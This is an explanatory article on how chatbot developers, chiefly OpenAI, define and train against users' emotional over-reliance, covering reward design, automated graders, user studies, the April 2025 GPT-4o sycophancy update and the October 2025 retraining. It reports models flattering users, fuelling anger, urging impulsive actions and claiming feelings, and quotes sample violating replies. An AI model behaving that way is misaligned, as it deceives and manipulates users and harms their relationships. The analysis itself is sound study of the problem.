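# Training chatbots to reduce users' emotional over-reliance

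## What emotional reliance on a chatbot is and how training can change it

Emotional reliance on a chatbot means turning to it for comfort or help managing feelings. People rely on general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for this, as well as companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI. This reliance is not harmful in itself, but some users come to need the chatbot so much that they neglect friends, sleep or work, or stop trusting their own judgment. Since 2025 several developers, OpenAI most publicly, have tried to make this less likely by changing how their models reply. They have asked clinicians to help describe the problem, built tests for it, and trained models to encourage users to seek support from other people.

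A developer can find out fairly quickly whether a model's replies have changed, but it takes much longer to find out whether users have become less dependent.

### Reliance, attachment, heavy use and over-reliance

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines emotional over-reliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. The paper focuses on the character of the reliance because other tests don't suit comfort well. Research on AI advice counts it as over-reliance when a person goes along with a system that is wrong, but comfort has no wrong answer to check against. A limit on quantity would not help much either, since someone would have to decide how many hours of comfort are too many.

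Three invented users illustrate the differences between heavy use, emotional reliance and attachment. A translator uses a chatbot eight hours a day for terminology and first drafts. Her use is heavy but not emotional, and when the service goes down she is annoyed and turns to her dictionaries. A nurse relies on a chatbot emotionally, writing to it about his worst night shifts because it helps him sleep. He also tells his sister about those shifts at the weekend, and would ring her sooner if he didn't have the app. A widower is attached to his chatbot. He has given it a name, wishes it good morning and would miss it badly, but he still keeps up his Thursday card game.

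The fourth, a student, began much as the nurse did. Now she opens the app between lectures to calm down, has stopped answering her flatmates because they "don't get it", asks the chatbot whether she is right to be angry, and panics during an outage. Only she shows emotional over-reliance, which is emotional reliance that has become compulsive or exclusive, or that harms the person's relationships, well-being, independent judgment or ability to meet their duties. Because she has dropped her flatmates for the chatbot, she also shows exclusive attachment, which is attachment to a chatbot that displaces relationships with people.

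*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Claude, rates attachment and dependency on separate scales. The attachment scale measures how far a person's identity and sense of worth have merged with the conversations. The dependency scale is based on one question: "What happens when the AI is unavailable?" Long sessions, vulnerable confessions and a preference for the chatbot over other help do not count as dependency if the person manages without it.

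Even with that rule, it can be hard to tell healthy use from dependency. One of their examples of moderate dependency is a user with chronic anxiety who talks to the chatbot three or four times a week, sees a therapist and has a supportive partner. When the chatbot is down, this user texts the partner or does breathing exercises, which is harder and takes longer but works. A clinician could reasonably consider this person's use healthy.

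Other bodies use different definitions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "emotional dependence" for something closer to a disorder, with craving, submission and self-deception, while OpenAI's working definition centres on exclusive attachment and its negative effects. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, which is about how someone uses the chatbot, from the harm that may result, so a transcript full of over-reliance does not prove harm.

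### How post-training shapes a reply

A language model first learns from a huge amount of text. Its manner and judgment take shape afterwards, in post-training, through examples and ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, describes the steps. People or existing models write ideal replies to a broad range of prompts, and the developer trains the new model to imitate those replies. The model then writes its own replies to further prompts. Each reply gets a score, called the reward, and over many rounds the developer adjusts the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely and replies like the low-scoring ones less likely.

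The model's behaviour depends heavily on where the score comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known method, raters compare replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Raters cannot judge every practice reply, so developers commonly train a second model, called a preference model, to predict the raters' choices, and use its predictions as the score. Developers can also use ratings from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in the product. OpenAI combines several signals, and their relative weight affects how the model behaves. The signals include correctness, safety, whether users like the reply, and agreement with OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave.

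Ratings of emotional conversations miss later harms because raters judge each reply on the spot. Regret, a neglected friendship or a habit of asking permission to be angry shows up days or weeks later, after the rating is done. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that training drifts towards plentiful signals, such as immediate approval. They add that revenue and retention targets reward continued conversation even when the person would be better off with less of it.

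*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how training on human ratings can produce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users when the situation calls for something else. Suppose raters somewhat prefer replies that accept the user's premise. A reward model trained on their choices can learn to favor agreement as a rule of thumb. Training the chatbot to maximize its score from that model can then turn a mild preference in the ratings into a strong one in the replies.

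Training could increase displays of affection in the same way. *INTIMA* (2025), a test of companion-like behaviour, has a category for replies that return or deepen the user's emotional framing, and notes that people often experience such replies positively. A relationship-seeking model behaves like a friend or partner, for instance by claiming feelings or showing a personal stake in the user. If raters like this behaviour, training will make it more common.

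People's preferences can favour flattery and affection from a chatbot, but they don't always, and how strongly they do so is unsettled. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) caution that raters favour validating replies only weakly and inconsistently, and often in cases where the user deserved agreement. *CompanionSim* (2026) points out that not everyone enjoys a chatbot that talks like a companion.

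Developers can use the same training process to reward other behaviour, for example by turning written criteria into the reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model drafts a checklist of 7 to 20 items for each medicine or science question, with labels ranging from "Essential" to "Pitfall". In the scoring that *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes, a judge model decides whether a reply meets each criterion, and the score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met. Criteria that describe things the reply should avoid have negative weights.

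In a hypothetical example, a user tells a chatbot that it is easier to talk to than her friends. In both of two possible replies, the chatbot says that this sounds lonely. In reply A, it adds that it cares about her and understands her better than her friends do. In reply B, it asks what has been going wrong with her friends and suggests talking to one of them about it. If raters give A 8 points and B 6, training on those scores alone favours A.

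Now add a checklist with these weights:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the feeling | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Encourages contact with other people | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Presents the chatbot as better than people | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Claims to have feelings for the user | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Checklist score | | −4 | +6 |

If the total reward is the raters' points plus *w* times the checklist score, A earns 8 − 4*w* and B earns 6 + 6*w*. B's reward is higher only when *w* is above 0.2, so training with a smaller *w* still favours A despite the checklist.

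Real reward systems are far messier, but a developer still has to decide what to write in the criteria and how heavily to weight them. Careless criteria can backfire. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a judge model told simply to value empathy or supportiveness may start rewarding agreement that leaves the user worse off.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's "taxonomies", guides that set out what sensitive conversations look like and which replies are ideal or undesired. In OpenAI's sample of a good reply, the chatbot thanks the user for a compliment, explains that it is there to add to what people give, not replace it, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. Clinicians wrote ideal replies, analysed and rated the models' replies, and advised on the general approach. OpenAI uses the taxonomies both to teach the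 model and to track its performance, so a good score shows that the model has learned OpenAI's idea of a good reply, but not that this idea is right.

### Automated graders and the three kinds of measurement

There are too many conversations to score by hand, so developers and researchers use automated graders for much of the work. An automated grader is a language model that takes a conversation and a policy or list of criteria, and outputs whether another model's reply complies. OpenAI's usual score is *not_unsafe*, which its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes as a check that the model produced nothing that OpenAI's policies disallow. A score of 0.90 means that 90 in 100 replies passed, but a reply can pass without being one a therapist would want to give.

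Graders can favour text they generated themselves, and the order of two replies can affect which one they prefer. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) makes the point that LLM judges in general can also give the same verdict every time and still disagree with people. A consistency check is easy to run, but its result can be mistaken for evidence of accuracy.

Developers measure a model's behaviour in three places.

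**Production traffic** consists of real conversations between users and the deployed chatbot. A monitoring system picks out conversations that show possible signs of trouble, and the developer estimates how many contain an undesired response, meaning a reply that does not fully comply with the taxonomy. This is the only one of the three that reflects ordinary use, but the relevant conversations are rare, which makes them hard to measure. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 shows over-reliance, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it finds 900 real cases and raises 9,990 false alarms, so about eleven in twelve flags are mistaken. Small changes to the detector can change the estimate a lot. Before a full launch, developers also run A/B tests, in which a small share of users receives the new model. These samples contain few relevant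 conversations, so the margins of error are wide.

**Offline evaluations** test a model on a prepared set of conversations rather than in real use. OpenAI fills them with hard cases on which earlier models did badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes them as closer to a "worst case", with typically very long conversations in which the earlier turns already contain a past model's bad replies. They are good for comparing two models on the same hard cases, but they can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary user gets a bad reply.

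Tests with a fixed script can also miss harm that builds up over a conversation. One supportive reply may be fine, but fifty that each make it a little easier to avoid other people are not. Dynamic evaluations try to catch this with a simulated user who reacts to the model's replies over many turns. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that summer's models, the standard test scores only the final reply, whereas the dynamic one reports the share of all the model's messages that comply. A conversation with nineteen harmless replies and one that urges the user to forget her friends would therefore score 0.95.

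**Ratings by clinicians** come from psychiatrists, psychologists or other practitioners who read replies and mark them as desirable or not. These ratings can also show whether an automated grader is reliable. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in conversations about adolescent mental health, is a careful example. Ten clinicians reviewed 30 simulated conversations, with three clinicians per conversation, without knowing which chatbot had written the replies. They scored every criterion as met, partly met or missed, and cited the relevant turns, before they saw the automated verdict. The researchers then compared two candidate graders with the clinicians' majority view and kept the closer one. Clinicians disagree with one another, so any account of what experts want is partly an average. They also rate the text of a reply, usually without meeting the person it was meant for.

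### From reply to well-being

All three measurements describe what the model writes, but the training achieves its purpose only if a changed reply changes what the user does and that change leaves the user better off. *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar distinction between tests of a model's output and outcomes for the user, and adds that repeated use feeds back over time. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), who score simulated conversations with an automated grader in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, also write that such evaluation must ultimately relate a model's behaviour to validated human outcomes.

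Each step can fail. The student from the earlier example may ignore a kind suggestion to call a flatmate and carry on typing. Or she may find the chatbot's new manner cold and move to a companion app, where the first developer has no data on her. In both cases the model's score improves but she is as dependent as before. She may also cut down and become less dependent, but end up lonelier and worse off because the chatbot was the only company she had that month.

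Each link therefore needs different evidence. Graders, prepared tests and clinicians can assess the chatbot's replies, within their limits. To study users' behaviour, researchers have to follow people and record how often they return to the chatbot, whether they see friends and what they do during an outage. Transcripts show only part of this. Sharma and colleagues look in transcripts for signs that a conversation has led a user astray, but they stress that the absence of such signs proves little, since someone who regrets acting on a chatbot's advice may never come back to mention it.

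Comparing heavy and light users can't show whether chatbots make people lonely, because lonely people may seek them out. Researchers can get clearer evidence by randomly assigning people to chatbots with different conversational styles and following both groups. To track well-being, they need validated measures of loneliness, distress and similar outcomes, repeated over weeks. They measure dependence with separate questionnaires. Only the user can answer items such as "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots," which *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) takes from an existing scale.

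## How emotional reliance became a training target, August 2024 to September 2025

OpenAI named emotional reliance as a risk in August 2024, in the *GPT-4o System Card*, its safety report on the model then behind ChatGPT. GPT-4o could hold a spoken conversation, replying in about a third of a second on average, roughly as fast as a person. OpenAI warned that such a humanlike voice could lead people to treat the model as a person and form a relationship with it. Some early testers had already used language that hinted at a bond, such as "This is our last day together."

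OpenAI thought these cases looked harmless. It also thought a chatbot might help lonely people, but that users who socialised with one might feel less need for human company, possibly at the expense of healthy relationships. It expected that remembering details about users would make the model more appealing and easier to depend on.

OpenAI published no test for any of this. The same document describes a safeguard against GPT-4o identifying people by their voices, and reports that the released model refused 98% of the requests it should refuse, up from 83% for an early version. For emotional reliance, OpenAI promised only further research, which it hoped would "more concretely define this risk area."

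### What ChatGPT conversations showed

The first results came in March 2025, when OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two studies. In one, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to analyse more than 3 million conversations without any person reading them. The model answered up to 25 questions about each conversation. It began with five broad questions, such as whether the conversation suggested loneliness or dependence on the chatbot. If the answer to one was yes, it went on to related, narrower questions, such as whether the user expressed affection or the chatbot used a pet name like "honey".

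The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's real-time speech feature, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", people who had ranked in the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. Neither group represents the 400 million people who then used ChatGPT each week, most of whom may never have spoken to it.

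Power users showed every emotional cue more often than the random sample did, and some cues more than twice as often. But emotional use was very uneven even among power users. In a closer analysis of about 6,000 who spoke mainly English, most showed any given cue rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth showed the cues regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of all their conversations. An average over all users would barely reflect these people's use.

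Over three months the cues mostly held steady or became less common, but they became more common for a small group. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in these people's lives caused the increase.

They also surveyed both groups and received 4,076 replies, 1,743 from power users. The groups gave similar answers, though power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would upset them. Only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. The researchers had enough English conversations from about 400 respondents to compare with their survey answers. Those who called ChatGPT a friend also showed more emotional cues in their conversations, so the classifiers were detecting something that users also reported.

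### The four-week trial

The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), was a randomised trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues gave participants special ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use these for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They recruited 2,539 people, and the 981 who finished received $100 each.

Each participant got one of three chatbots at random: text only, a voice with a deliberately engaging personality, or a voice with a more distant, professional one. Participants were also split at random by conversation topic. One group got personal prompts, such as a request for help reflecting on a treasured memory, another got practical prompts, such as how to budget, and a third could talk about anything. This made nine combinations, with about 109 people in each.

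Questionnaires measured four outcomes: loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so the trial could not detect changes in either during the first few days.

| Comparison | Did chance decide? | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Voice or text | Yes | Less loneliness, dependence and problematic use with voice, after adjustment for time spent |
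| Personal or open-ended topics | Yes | More loneliness but less dependence and problematic use with personal topics, after the same adjustment; no significant difference at longer use |
| Engaging or distant voice | Yes | More emotional cues from the engaging chatbot, no clear change in users' own cues |
| Longer or shorter use | No | More loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and less contact with people, among longer users |

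The first two results are less certain than they look. How long people talked may have depended partly on the chatbot or topic they were assigned, in which case adjusting for it could bias the randomized comparison. The advantage of voice also faded with longer use, and people who used the distant voice for longer had less contact with others and more problematic use than people who used text.

On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but saw less of other people. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

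Phang and colleagues analysed the trial's 31,857 conversations and found no significant evidence that users behaved differently with the two voices. The researchers had made the engaging voice warmer, and its replies did contain more emotional cues, but users did not clearly become more emotional. If a warmer manner had little effect on users, a developer can't assume that a cooler one will make them less dependent.

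However, the trial was not well suited to detecting such an effect. The researchers changed the personality with written instructions rather than retraining. The text chatbot, which had no special instructions, produced more emotional cues than either voice. Participants also did not choose the voice they talked to, or often the topic, and four weeks may be too short for an attachment to form.

### Heavy use and dependence

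The link between heavy use and worse outcomes drew the most attention. The tenth of participants who used the chatbot most had less contact with other people by the end and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. But even the heaviest user in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged less than half an hour a day with the chatbot, and the average participant spent a little over five minutes.

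The link also doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, because participants decided for themselves how long to talk, and it is hard to interpret. Phang and colleagues report that people who had less social contact at the start tended to use the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and that people who used it more tended to lose social contact over the month (−0.217). The second correlation is stronger, but it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in how people's social contact changed.

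These two findings suggest a spiral in which isolated people turn to the chatbot and become more isolated. Yet people who started with little social contact tended to gain some by the end (−0.069). The researchers suggest that this may be regression to the mean. Someone who answers a questionnaire during an unusually lonely week will probably report more social contact a month later, whatever they do in between.

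The trial's main analysis adjusts for starting scores, which reduces the problem but cannot remove it. A man whose relationship ends in the second week of the trial might stop going out and talk to the chatbot every night. His final answers would show less social contact and more dependence, and his account would show heavy use. The breakup would have caused both the heavy use and the changes in his answers, and nobody could have predicted it from what he answered on the first day.

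A trial that randomly assigned people to long or short daily use would give a clearer answer. Later observational research has found evidence that chatbot use and loneliness each predict the other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, growing chatbot use predicted growing loneliness. With a broader measure of social connection, they found only that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more.

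The case for changing the model held whether chatbot use caused loneliness or resulted from it. If a lonely person already talks to ChatGPT every night, it matters whether the replies make it easier or harder to call a friend. The studies also found signs of dependence concentrated among a small number of heavy users, which suggested focusing on them.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, about a month after the two studies, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. By the company's account, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI listed emotional over-reliance among the safety concerns this behaviour raised, but published no measurement of whether users had become more reliant. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

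OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the next day, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A second post, on 2 May, explained that in training the model OpenAI had combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data, and that each had looked like an improvement by itself. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check."

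A new reward can have this effect even if the developer leaves the old safeguards in place. In the earlier example of a user who finds a chatbot easier to talk to than her friends, reply A flattered her and reply B encouraged her to talk to one of them. With a checklist weight of 0.25, A scores 7 points and B scores 7.5, so training favours B. If users' thumbs-up ratings add one point to A, it scores 8 and training favours A instead, even though the checklist hasn't changed.

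According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI's offline evaluations before launch missed the update's sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but they had not been explicitly told to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because the A/B test results were good.

Those A/B tests were a poor safeguard against this fault. OpenAI judges them partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well on the tests too. The company also looks at usage patterns, but a user who is becoming dependent may look like a satisfied customer who comes back often.

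After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might help detect replies that please someone today but annoy them next week, but it could miss exclusive attachment, because a person can be very satisfied with a chatbot for months while losing touch with their friends.

### GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the menu. Many users protested, and some described the change as a bereavement. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the #Keep4o campaign, quotes a user who said of a companion called Rui that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui." Another user compared using the new model to meeting a new person. Within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again, and it withdrew the model permanently in 2026.

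The protest showed that some people were attached to one particular model, and that its replacement did not feel like the same companion to them, even though it came from the same company and ran in the same app. In the survey from the previous November, some users had already said that a change in ChatGPT's personality would distress them.

It is harder to say how many of the protesters were over-reliant. Losing GPT-4o put them in the situation that Sharma and colleagues' dependency scale covers, but a post about missing a chatbot doesn't show whether the writer slept badly for a week or was only briefly annoyed. People who post under a campaign hashtag are also likely to be more upset than most users.

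The return of GPT-4o also limited the benefit of improving GPT-5's replies. The people most attached to GPT-4o had the strongest reason to go back to it, and the improvements could not help them while they used it.

*Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which OpenAI published on 26 August, said that the company's goal was not to hold people's attention and that it was working on targeted improvements in emotional reliance, mental health emergencies and sycophancy. OpenAI was under growing pressure to act. The post referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people who had used ChatGPT during acute crises, and on the same day the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company.

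OpenAI's post reported that GPT-5 had made "meaningful improvements" in avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance, but gave no figure for them. It also said that GPT-5 reduced non-ideal replies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o, but that figure covers only mental health emergencies. A model can get better at responding to someone in immediate danger without getting better at responding to someone who has gradually stopped seeing friends.

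The company also admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke its own rules. OpenAI said it was working on this problem and on keeping the model's behaviour consistent across conversations. ChatGPT already suggested breaks during very long sessions.

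This weakness matters especially for emotional reliance because the March studies had found signs of dependence mainly among the heaviest users, who are also likely to have some of the longest conversations. A model could therefore pass a test made of short exchanges and still behave worst with the users most likely to be dependent on it.

### A missing definition and a missing test

By September 2025 OpenAI had said publicly that it wanted to reduce unhealthy reliance, but it had not published a definition precise enough to train on. A grader told only to score replies on whether they "avoid unhealthy reliance" wouldn't know whether the chatbot may say it enjoyed a conversation, or whether it should mention other people every time a user sounds lonely.

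The measures from the March studies were not suited to scoring replies during training. The trial's questionnaires measure a person's state after days or weeks of use, so they can't score a single reply. The classifiers are fast enough, and OpenAI published their instructions, but they detect emotional cues and do not judge whether a reply is good. Suppose a chatbot writes, "That sounds hard, sweetie. Could you ring your sister tonight?" The classifier for pet names would flag this reply, even though it encourages the user to talk to someone else. It would not flag a reply that calmly advised her to stop bothering with her sister.

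Phang and colleagues had left open the more basic question of whether any measure taken from individual conversations could predict how users would fare in the long run.

OpenAI had not published a test for emotional reliance either, so outside researchers had no conversations, grading rules or scores with which to check its claim about GPT-5. The company was already working with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries, including psychiatrists, paediatricians and general practitioners, and was setting up an advisory group on mental health, youth development and human-computer interaction. It published a working definition of emotional reliance and its first figures on it in October 2025, when it announced that it had retrained GPT-5.

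## How clinicians and OpenAI defined the problem and retrained GPT-5, October 2025

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, with a retrained version. That day's entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes better responses to distress and referrals to crisis resources, but does not mention emotional reliance. OpenAI did not explain its work on emotional reliance until 27 October, when it published a blog post about sensitive conversations, test scores for the old and new versions, and a new rule in its Model Spec.

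In the blog post, OpenAI describes a five-step process. It defines a problem, begins to measure it, asks outside experts to review its definitions and policies, retrains the model and changes the product, and then measures again. It applied these steps to psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance.

### Defining unhealthy reliance

OpenAI uses its emotional reliance taxonomy to separate healthy engagement from "concerning patterns of use". The one example it gives of a concerning pattern is a user showing possible signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of their well-being, obligations or relationships with other people.

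Under this definition, the nurse and the widower from the earlier examples are using the chatbot in a healthy way, but the student who has stopped answering her flatmates is not.

Other cases are harder to classify. A man who has just moved to a town where he knows nobody might talk only to ChatGPT in the evenings. His attachment may be exclusive, but he hasn't given up any friendships for it. A woman might see her friends as often as ever but sleep four hours a night because she stays up talking to the chatbot. Her attachment harms her, though it isn't exclusive. OpenAI introduces its example with "such as", so the full taxonomy may cover both people, but the published sentence doesn't make clear whether it does.

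A later public taxonomy by Nguyen and colleagues shows how much detail a full definition needs. It lists 14 behaviours related to over-reliance. The researchers looked for these behaviours in 114 conversations that adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, and found at least one in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. They found visible harm in 10.5% of the conversations. These are companion apps, so the figures don't carry over to ChatGPT, but a chatbot that reacted to every sign would interrupt most of these conversations, usually without any visible harm to prevent. The researchers recommend reacting to signs that recur and combine. OpenAI has not explained whether one sentence is enough to count under its own taxonomy or whether it looks for a pattern.

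Three former officials of US consumer protection agencies, writing for Georgetown Law (2025), criticised OpenAI for not explaining why it chose its three areas and left out others, such as substance abuse. This criticism is only partly fair. OpenAI said it started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common mental health emergencies, their symptoms are intense, and its work on suicide already addressed the most acute form of depression. For emotional reliance, it gave no reason beyond a link to its earlier research.

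### Turning the definition into a test

To measure the problem, OpenAI has to judge whether the user in a conversation shows signs of over-reliance and whether the model responds well.

OpenAI created a new offline evaluation of the model's replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations. An automated grader checks the replies against OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment to produce a not_unsafe score. OpenAI did not publish those policies, and the Model Spec is not a full substitute because the company acknowledges that the public version may leave out details.

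According to WIRED's *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs* (2025), OpenAI has not disclosed exactly how it identifies users in distress, but it can take their chat history into account. For instance, if someone who has never discussed science suddenly claims a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, the change could be a sign of delusion.

A user's history could matter even more for detecting reliance. A detector that reads one conversation at a time would treat "I'd rather talk to you" the same way whether the user has just argued with a friend or has typed it every night for two months, even though the meaning differs.

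### What the clinicians did

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on 4 August 2025, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of emotional dependency. It also said that physicians had helped it build scoring guides for complex conversations with many turns. By October, its Global Physician Network had grown to nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, who between them had practised in 60 countries.

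More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners supported the work on sensitive conversations by writing ideal replies, analysing or rating the models' replies, or giving general advice. The total includes everyone who helped, however small their contribution. OpenAI did not publish how many clinicians did each job, or how many worked on reliance rather than on psychosis or suicide. For the final comparison of models, it reported that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies, 507 of them in conversations that indicated emotional reliance.

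OpenAI's account suggests that the clinicians took part in training, although Georgetown Law thought it more likely that they only judged the model afterwards. The clinicians wrote ideal replies, which is a normal way to prepare training examples, and OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) says that the physicians' input directly informed model training. OpenAI did not say whether the model learned to imitate their replies or whether graders used them as a standard of comparison.

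Georgetown Law also asked how independent the clinicians were and whether they could influence the company when their recommendations conflicted with its commercial goals. OpenAI does not answer these questions in its posts.

A separate group, the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, advises OpenAI on products, research and policy, but the company remains responsible for its decisions. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced the members on 14 October, after the retrained model came out. OpenAI had already consulted many of them informally, for example about parental controls, but it does not credit the council with writing or rating the replies.

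### The new rule in the Model Spec

The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) adds a section called "Respect real-world ties". It allows users to see ChatGPT as a companion, but the model must not take part in any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". The model should help users make their own decisions rather than decide for them, and it must not increase emotional closeness on its own initiative, for example by starting to flirt.

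OpenAI gave this section "root" authority, the highest of five levels, which means users and developers can't override it, though they can change many of the model's default behaviours. If a user asks ChatGPT to be the only friend they need, the model is still supposed to support their ties to other people. The same rule applies when a company builds a companion app on an OpenAI model. By comparison, the Model Spec's rule against lying has only "user" authority, so an explicit instruction can override it.

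Short examples show how OpenAI wants the model to apply the rule:

| What the user writes | Acceptable reply | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| They are developing romantic feelings for the chatbot | Such closeness is natural, and fine if it doesn't harm relationships or make the user withdraw | The chatbot feels a special connection too and sees the user as nobody else could |
| They may stop talking to all their friends | A short break can be fine, but could they tell their friends how they feel, or talk to someone else they trust? | People let you down, so focus on what you have here |
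| They wonder whether to break up with someone | Only they can decide, but when did their feelings start to change? | Yes, it is time to move on |
| They feel a little lonely tonight | The chatbot is sorry to hear it, and offers to talk about that or something else | The chatbot wishes it could hold the user, and talking to them makes it happy |

The examples are much more useful to a grader than an instruction to "avoid unhealthy reliance". The acceptable reply in the last example does not mention other people, so the model need not do so every time a user sounds lonely. That seems sensible for a single evening, but if the same user sent the same message every night for a month, the model could give the acceptable reply each time and never mention anyone else. None of the section's examples covers a pattern like this.

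OpenAI's wording also varies. In its release notes, OpenAI describes the new section as discouraging language or behaviour that could contribute to "isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant". Taken literally, this wording covers the nurse's harmless habit, which would count as healthy rather than concerning use under the taxonomy.

One can't tell from the rule how the retrained model behaved. OpenAI published the rule more than three weeks after releasing the model and said it made longstanding goals more explicit, so the training may have used an earlier or more detailed text. OpenAI also warns in the Model Spec that its deployed models do not yet fully follow that document.

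### The example reply

OpenAI's blog post includes one sample reply for emotional reliance, to a user who writes that they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The user's message begins "That's why", but OpenAI left out what came before it, so readers can't tell whether the user had just described an argument or years of isolation.

The chatbot first thanks the user and says it is "really glad" they enjoy talking with it. Someone who has just admitted to preferring a chatbot may feel embarrassed, and a lecture could make them defensive. The chatbot then sets a limit by saying, "I'm here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them." It corrects the user's idea that a chatbot can replace people, but doesn't criticise them for having it.

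Next, the chatbot says that people can surprise the user, challenge them and show that they care in ways a screen can't. It adds that the user can come back "anytime", but deserves connection with others too. Finally, it asks what makes talking to it feel easier or better than talking to people.

The sample reply is deliberately warm. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an OpenAI employee's essay in the newsletter reservoirsamples, describes the aim as a ChatGPT that is warm and helpful "without seeking to form emotional bonds with the user" and without implying that it has an inner life. The reply comes close to that limit. It says the chatbot is "really glad" the user enjoys their talks, and under the Model Spec, a chatbot commits a violation if it tells a lonely user it is happy to talk to them. A grader would have to distinguish the acceptable reply, which is about the user's enjoyment,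 from one about the chatbot's own.

In Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, Casey Newton objected to the closing question because it keeps the conversation going and invites the user to compliment the chatbot. He doubted that anyone trying to make a person less dependent on them would start by asking what the person likes so much about them.

The question is defensible because the answer could help the chatbot respond more usefully. The user might have friends who interrupt, be afraid of being judged, or have nobody else awake at two in the morning, and each of these is a different problem. Ending the conversation could also feel like a rejection. For mental health discussions, the Model Spec tells the model never to "change or quit the conversation".

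But the chatbot could learn much the same thing without asking for a comparison that favours it, for example by asking, "Is there anyone you used to find easy to talk to?" This would also continue the conversation, but the user would be thinking about a person. The sample reply mentions no particular person and suggests no next step, whereas the Model Spec's example about friends suggests telling those friends how the user feels.

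OpenAI describes another part of the Model Spec as a commitment not to optimise replies for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". A closing question doesn't break that commitment if it helps the user. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of different ways to end a reply, so there is no evidence on whether a closing question leads people back to their friends or keeps them chatting.

### Retraining, break reminders and rerouting

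In the fourth step, OpenAI changes the model and the product around it. Three changes from August to October 2025 affected emotional conversations in different ways.

| Change | Date | Effect | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminders | 4 August | A pop-up suggests a break, but the replies stay the same | During long sessions |
| Rerouting | In testing by late September | A different model answers the message | When the system detects a sensitive or emotional topic |
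| Retraining | 3 October | The default model itself replies differently | Whenever that model answers |

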